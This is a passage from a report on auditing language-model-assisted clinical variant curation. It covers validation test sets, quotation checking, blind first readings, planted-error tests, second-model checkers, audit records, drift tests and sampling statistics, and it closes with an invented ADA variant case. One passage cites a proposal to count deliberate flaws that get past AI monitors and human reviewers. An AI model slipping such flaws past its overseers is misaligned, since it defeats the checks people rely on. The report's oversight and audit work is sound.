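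A more useful rule would state what the human must do before signing. CIViC's requirement to read the paper first is the best existing example, because it is specific enough for an editor to ask about and a curator to answer honestly with yes or no. A panel could also require that a person, not the model, run the literature search, and that the record name both who read each paper and who approved the classification. Such a rule would still not show how many errors get through, but it would stop a laboratory from treating a signature as proof that someone read the paper.

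## Ways to audit machine-assisted curation

No laboratory or expert panel appears to have published a full audit of a language model in curation, from validation to the correction of old reports. Researchers have tried many of the individual checks, though often in other fields. Each check catches only some errors, and the main resource needed is expert time. The estimates below assume that a curator takes half an hour to read and grade a paper.

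### Validation before use

A laboratory can test a model by running it on papers that its curators have already graded, so the test covers the laboratory's own genes, prompts and library access.

The test set should include many more than AcmGENTIC's 29 papers in which the variant protein worked normally. Even with 100 such papers, a model that judged 83 correctly would have a true rate between about 74% and 89%. The set also needs decoys, such as papers on a neighbouring variant in the same gene, to measure how often the model credits evidence to the wrong variant. Some papers should date from after the model's training data ends, to limit leakage.

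The answer key needs two independent readers. In *Evaluating Language Models for Biomedical Fact-Checking*, Reisle, Grisdale and colleagues (2025) asked experts whether passages from papers supported claims in the style of CIViC's cancer entries. The experts agreed 77.9% of the time. Two readers would need 200 hours for 200 papers.

Validation can miss a problem that affects only one gene. To show with 95% confidence that a model misreads fewer than 5% of the papers on a gene, a laboratory would need to test it on 59 of them and find no mistakes. Few genes have that many suitable papers, so most laboratories would have to pool genes with similar assays. *Large Language Models for Variant-Centric Functional Evidence Mining* also recommends repeating the tests with small changes to the prompt and format. Laboratories need to repeat the whole validation for each new model version.

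### A quotation for every claim

Many tools attach a quoted passage and its location to each finding. Software can then check every quotation against the paper with very little computation and catch invented passages and wrong references.

In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026) checked the quotations and classifications that three AI tools produced from 102 papers mentioning a weather pattern called the Spanish plume. Every quotation from two coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, matched the source word for word. Google's NotebookLM altered 7 of its 101 quotations, and fewer than half of the rest were on the page it gave. But all three tools often misjudged what a paper was about. Of the 84 papers that mentioned the pattern only in passing, they classified between 40% and 79% as substantial discussions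 of it.

A genuine quotation may also support only part of a claim. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, had 14 models answer 222 questions from medical guidelines. Claude Opus 5 attached genuine quotations to 98.0% of its claims, but they fully supported only 37.1%. The best model, GPT-5-mini, reached 78.3%. In one case, the claim was that a pregnant woman should start low-dose aspirin at 12 weeks, but the quotation recommending aspirin didn't include a starting time. The missing support was often elsewhere in the text, and a further search raised Claude's figure to 85.1%, so a reviewer shouldn't treat every incomplete quotation as an error. For PS3, a laboratory could require separate quotations for the variant's name, the result and the controls, since a mistake in any of them can change the points.

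Reviewers also have to check the quotation's context in the paper. *ProReviewer* (2026) describes an AI system that reviews manuscripts and logs its evidence. Human checkers found that the log supported 98.3% of the system's points, but only 87.2% of the cited log entries were faithful to the manuscript. One main cause of the errors was that the system read a number from the wrong row or column, usually in a table with merged or multi-level headings. A quotation from a table should therefore include the row label and all the column headings.

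Showing reviewers the source passage seems to help them. In *Cutting chart-review time and improving database accuracy in inflammatory bowel disease* (Neuse, Janssen and colleagues, 2026), three doctors and a medical student extracted data from patients' records. They were 68% accurate unaided and 89% accurate when they corrected a model's answers with the source passage highlighted. The median time per patient fell from 9.4 to 3.6 minutes. The study was small and included no planted errors, so it doesn't show how often reviewers would catch a wrong answer that came with a convincing quotation.

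### Refusing uncertain matches

AcmGENTIC gives no answer when it can't match the variant, and it records how it made each match. A laboratory could accept the exact matches and send the rest to a curator. On the benchmark, the curator would have received 182 of o4-mini's 466 pairs, or 39%. Checking a name should take less than half an hour, but checking that many is still a lot of work.

The rule should stop the model from assigning evidence to the wrong variant in many cases. It can't help if the paper misnames the variant, or if the model finds the right name but reads the wrong row. The benchmark had no decoys, so nobody knows how many false matches the rule prevents.

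### Reading the paper before seeing the answer

In a blind first reading, which applies "commit then compare" to curation, the curator records an evidence code and strength before the software shows the model's. This catches most kinds of misreading, unless the curator makes the same mistake. It does not detect papers that both the curator and the model missed.

*GOFlowLLM* illustrates the risk of reviewing a model's findings without opening the source article. Four curators reviewed the tool's findings on microRNAs, small molecules that reduce gene activity. They usually decided from the model's written reasoning alone, and the time per paper fell from about 30 minutes to between 5 and 10. But the model identified the target gene correctly only about 75% of the time.

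A blind reading loses most of the time that machine assistance saves. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) offers a way to decide when full checking is worthwhile. It tested an AI reviewer on AI-drafted figures from company accounts. The reviewer caught 32% of planted errors when it could look up one line of the accounts, 48% with three lines and 100% with nine. Checking all nine would take 27 minutes, and the paper treated a missed error as equivalent to 10 hours of work, so full checking was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of drafts were wrong. By the same reasoning, if 1% of a model's readings contain a serious error, a half-hour reading is worthwhile when the harm from a missed error is equivalent to more than 50 hours of work. The harm from a mistaken diagnosis that leads to surgery easily exceeds that.

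A laboratory that can't read everything blind could do so for variants near a threshold and a random tenth of the rest. The random tenth would also give an ongoing estimate of the model's error rate. In *criTRia*, curators score the evidence before GPT-5.5 drafts any text, so the draft can't influence the first score. No trial appears to have compared blind first reading with ordinary review in curation.

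### Planted errors

A laboratory can measure what share of errors its reviewers catch by putting known errors into the model's drafts. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes a similar test for AI companies, which would count the deliberate flaws that get past both AI monitors and human reviewers. Nobody appears to have tried such a test with variant curators.

The test can be small. In the earlier illustration with 10,000 VUS, experts had to catch about 89% of false upgrades. If reviewers catch all of 26 planted false upgrades, the laboratory can be 95% confident that their catch rate for such errors is above 89%. If they miss one, the laboratory needs a total of 42 planted upgrades to have the same confidence. Reviewing 42 drafts takes 21 hours, plus the time to prepare them.

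The planted errors have to resemble real ones. An organiser could swap a normal result with an abnormal one, count a family twice, or change 8 control variants to 18. Some tests should remove a relevant paper from the search results. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in 10 psychology papers and gave the papers to AI reviewers. Every system missed the same seven errors, all of which were deletions.

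The result is weak evidence of how well reviewers catch kinds of error that nobody thought to plant. Reviewers may also become more careful if they see too many planted errors, so the organiser should place only a few among the ordinary work. The software must remove every planted error before a report or database entry goes out.

### A second model as checker

A second model can read the same paper and flag answers that look wrong. The best test of this in curation comes from Reisle and colleagues, who trained a small version of Llama 3.1 to check CIViC's entries against their sources. The model read each entry's evidence three times, and the software flagged the entry if any answer was unexpected.

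People then checked 90 randomly chosen entries and found errors in 4 of the 14 flagged entries and 3 of the other 76. Checking only the flagged entries would have meant reading 16% of the sample and finding 57% of its errors. Because the sample contained only seven errors, the true share of errors found this way could be anywhere from 18% to 90%. People had curated these entries, and a checker might do worse on another model's errors because it could make the same ones.

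There is good evidence that models share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses. The overlap was greater between models from the same company and between more accurate models, so using two of the best models doesn't guarantee an independent check. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between different kinds of AI judge, and only small gains from combining them.

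Litvak's results are more encouraging. The best system caught 71 of the 100 planted errors, and 93 were caught by at least one system. But Litvak did not measure false alarms, which a laboratory's experts would have to spend time checking.

Reviewers should treat a second model's objection as a reason to open the paper, but they should never treat its agreement as approval. They also shouldn't rely on its explanation, since 14% of GPT-4.1's explanations in the CIViC work had major errors.

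### Records that let someone retrace the work

The review *Generative AI and Language Models in Human Genetics and Health* recommends reporting the model version, access date and prompting strategy. The prompt can affect the output: OtoVCE produced 8.8 times as many PS4 codes at moderate strength or above after Ye and colleagues added one cue to its prompt.

A laboratory should save the model's answer as well, because it may be impossible to reproduce. Aronson and colleagues tracked a "fingerprint" that OpenAI supplied to identify the system's configuration. The answers varied between runs even though the fingerprint never changed. Some products, including NotebookLM in the Spanish plume study, don't show their version.

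The record of the search should list every paper found, the databases searched, the account used and any site that blocked the software. In the same study, Codex found 42 of the 102 papers without a university library login and 82 with one. Claude Code's count rose from 15 to 79. Without these details, a later curator could mistake a paywall for a lack of evidence.

Records also need to distinguish a person's decision from a model's. *PARIS* (2026), a system for writing literature reviews, saves its queries, scores and reasons, but its log doesn't show whether a person made a decision or delegated it to the AI. *ARISMA* (2026), a set of proposed guidelines, calls for a record of which fields the AI filled in, which a person entered and which someone confirmed against the source. For curation, the record should also include the reviewer's changes and the time spent, as it did in the software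 in Neuse's study. Auditors could then pick out quick approvals to check, such as one made after only 20 seconds.

Storing the records is cheap, and keeping them takes little extra work if the software fills in most of each one, but records alone do not prevent errors.

### Repeated runs on a fixed test set

To detect drift, a laboratory can run the same papers through the model every month. Ordinary variation between runs limits how small a change the laboratory can detect. In the GPT-4 study, the standard deviation was 2 points for the first prompt's sensitivity and 8.6 for the accuracy of "benign" answers. With that much variation, comparing five current runs with five earlier ones would reveal changes of more than about 2.5 points in sensitivity and 11 in accuracy. With twenty runs each time, the threshold for accuracy would fall to about 5 points.

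The laboratory should also compare the old and new versions' answers paper by paper. If the new version corrects five old mistakes and makes five new ones, its accuracy stays the same, but the new mistakes could affect how five patients' variants are classified.

Computing costs are usually minor. Running a set of 100 papers five times a month takes 6,000 readings a year, which would cost $2.40 at the $0.0004 per variant that Ye and colleagues paid for DeepSeek-V3, though stronger models cost much more. The test will miss drift on kinds of paper that aren't in the set, and it loses its value if the papers and answers enter a model's training data.

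### What a random sample can show

A clean audit proves less than it may seem to. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of finding no errors in *n* randomly chosen items is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% gives the highest error rate that is still plausible with 95% confidence, which is roughly 3/*n*:

| Items checked, no errors found | Highest plausible error rate | Possible errors in two million variants | Expert hours |
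|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 190,000 | 15 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 20,000 | 150 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 2,000 | 1,500 |

These figures assume that the auditors catch every error. If they miss 30%, finding no errors in 300 items shows only that the error rate is below about 1.4%. Errors also cluster, because a model that misreads a table may get every variant in it wrong. If the 300 items come from 60 papers with five variants each, and errors within a paper have a correlation of 0.5, the audit is equivalent to checking only about 100 independent items, which raises the limit to 3% even if the auditors catch every error.

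The audit sample should include papers that the model rejected. Suppose the model keeps 90 relevant papers and rejects 1,000 others. If curators read 300 of the rejected papers and find three relevant ones, the model has probably missed about 10 relevant papers and found about 90% of them. This sample can't reveal papers that the search never returned, so a curator also has to repeat the search independently for some variants.

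Random sampling is a poor way to find the errors that change a patient's report. Suppose a laboratory has 10,000 classified variants, of which 1,000 are close to a class boundary, and the model has misread evidence for 4% of variants both among these and among the rest. If half of the errors near a boundary change the class, compared with one in 40 elsewhere, then 20 variants near a boundary and 9 of the other 9,000 are in the wrong class. A random audit of 300 variants would find about one of these 29 errors, while an audit of 300 variants near a boundary would find about six.

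The laboratory should still reserve some of the sample for the other variants. If it checks 60 of them and finds no errors, their error rate could still be as high as 4.9%, so the check provides only weak assurance. To estimate the overall error rate, the laboratory must weight each group's error rate by the group's true size.

Auditors can start with the variants whose class changes when one paper is removed or its evidence reversed, which software can find by recalculating each classification. The current point total doesn't reliably show which variants are near a class boundary, because a false code may have moved a variant away from one. For example, a variant with 8 points is "likely pathogenic", but if 4 of those points come from one paper that only the model has read, it would be a VUS without that paper.

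### Finding every affected classification

A laboratory that discovers a bad paper or a faulty model version needs to find every classification that relied on it. This requires a database that links each paper to the evidence taken from it, the codes, the classifications and the patients' reports.

*Advancing Scientific Annotation* describes part of such a system, called LEAP, and reports that reviewers used it to annotate 750 genetics papers. They recorded 5,309 links between variants and individuals, and 529 family links that could help prevent double counting. The programming interfaces described in *ClinGen API platform for classification of human genetic variants* could help software find related public records. Neither source reports a test of reopening classifications after an error.

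The search also has to follow the indirect links that PS1 and PM5 create between variants. It will miss anything that curators recorded only in free text, and any copies that other laboratories made.

Curators can recheck a classification without starting again. In *Scaling genomic reanalysis to unlock diagnoses and transform rare disease care*, a first review of 310 flagged variants averaged 5 minutes per variant and left 57 for a second review, which averaged 3 minutes. At those rates, both reviews would take about 29 hours in total. Rereading papers would take longer, but software can first remove the suspect evidence code and recalculate each variant's class, so that curators start with the variants whose class depends on that code.

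### One variant from search to correction

The invented *ADA* case from the start of this report can show how the records work together. Here the laboratory uses a model and requires a blind first reading for experiments but not for case reports.

| Step | What happens | What the record keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Search | The software finds 14 papers through the laboratory's library account | Search terms, date, databases, all 14 papers |
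| Screening | The model keeps 3 papers and rejects 11. A curator reads 2 of the rejects and finds nothing relevant | Reasons for each rejection, and which papers the curator read |
| Matching | The model matches the variant in two papers and refuses to match it in the third, which uses older numbering. The curator finds that the third paper concerns another variant | Names used, type of match, curator's decision |
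| Experiment | The curator reads the enzyme paper and chooses PS3 at strong (4 points). The software then shows that the model agrees | Both answers, and quotations for the result and controls |
| Case report | The model proposes PM3 at moderate (2 points) with a genuine quotation that names both of the patient's variants. The curator accepts it after 40 seconds | Model version, prompt, quotation, time spent |
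| Report | The total is 6, and a director signs the variant out as likely pathogenic | Codes, points, signature, report number, ClinVar entry |

Four months later, an auditor checking a different variant finds that the model misread a table with merged column headings. The model had placed two variants on opposite copies of a gene when the patient had inherited both from the same parent. The laboratory searches for every PM3 code that this model version took from a table and finds them in 240 classifications. Software recalculates these classifications without the code, and 31 change class. The *ADA* variant is one of them, because its total falls from 6 to 4.

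Curators first reread the papers behind those 31, which takes about 16 hours, and then start on the other 209. The table in the *ADA* case report shows that both of the patient's variants came from the mother. The curator removes PM3, and the variant becomes a VUS. The laboratory sends the doctor an amended report, corrects its ClinVar entry and reopens another variant whose classification had relied on this one. The old classification stays in the record with the date and reason for the change. The doctor arranges a test of the child's own enzyme activity. The laboratory also adds the misread table to its fixed test set.
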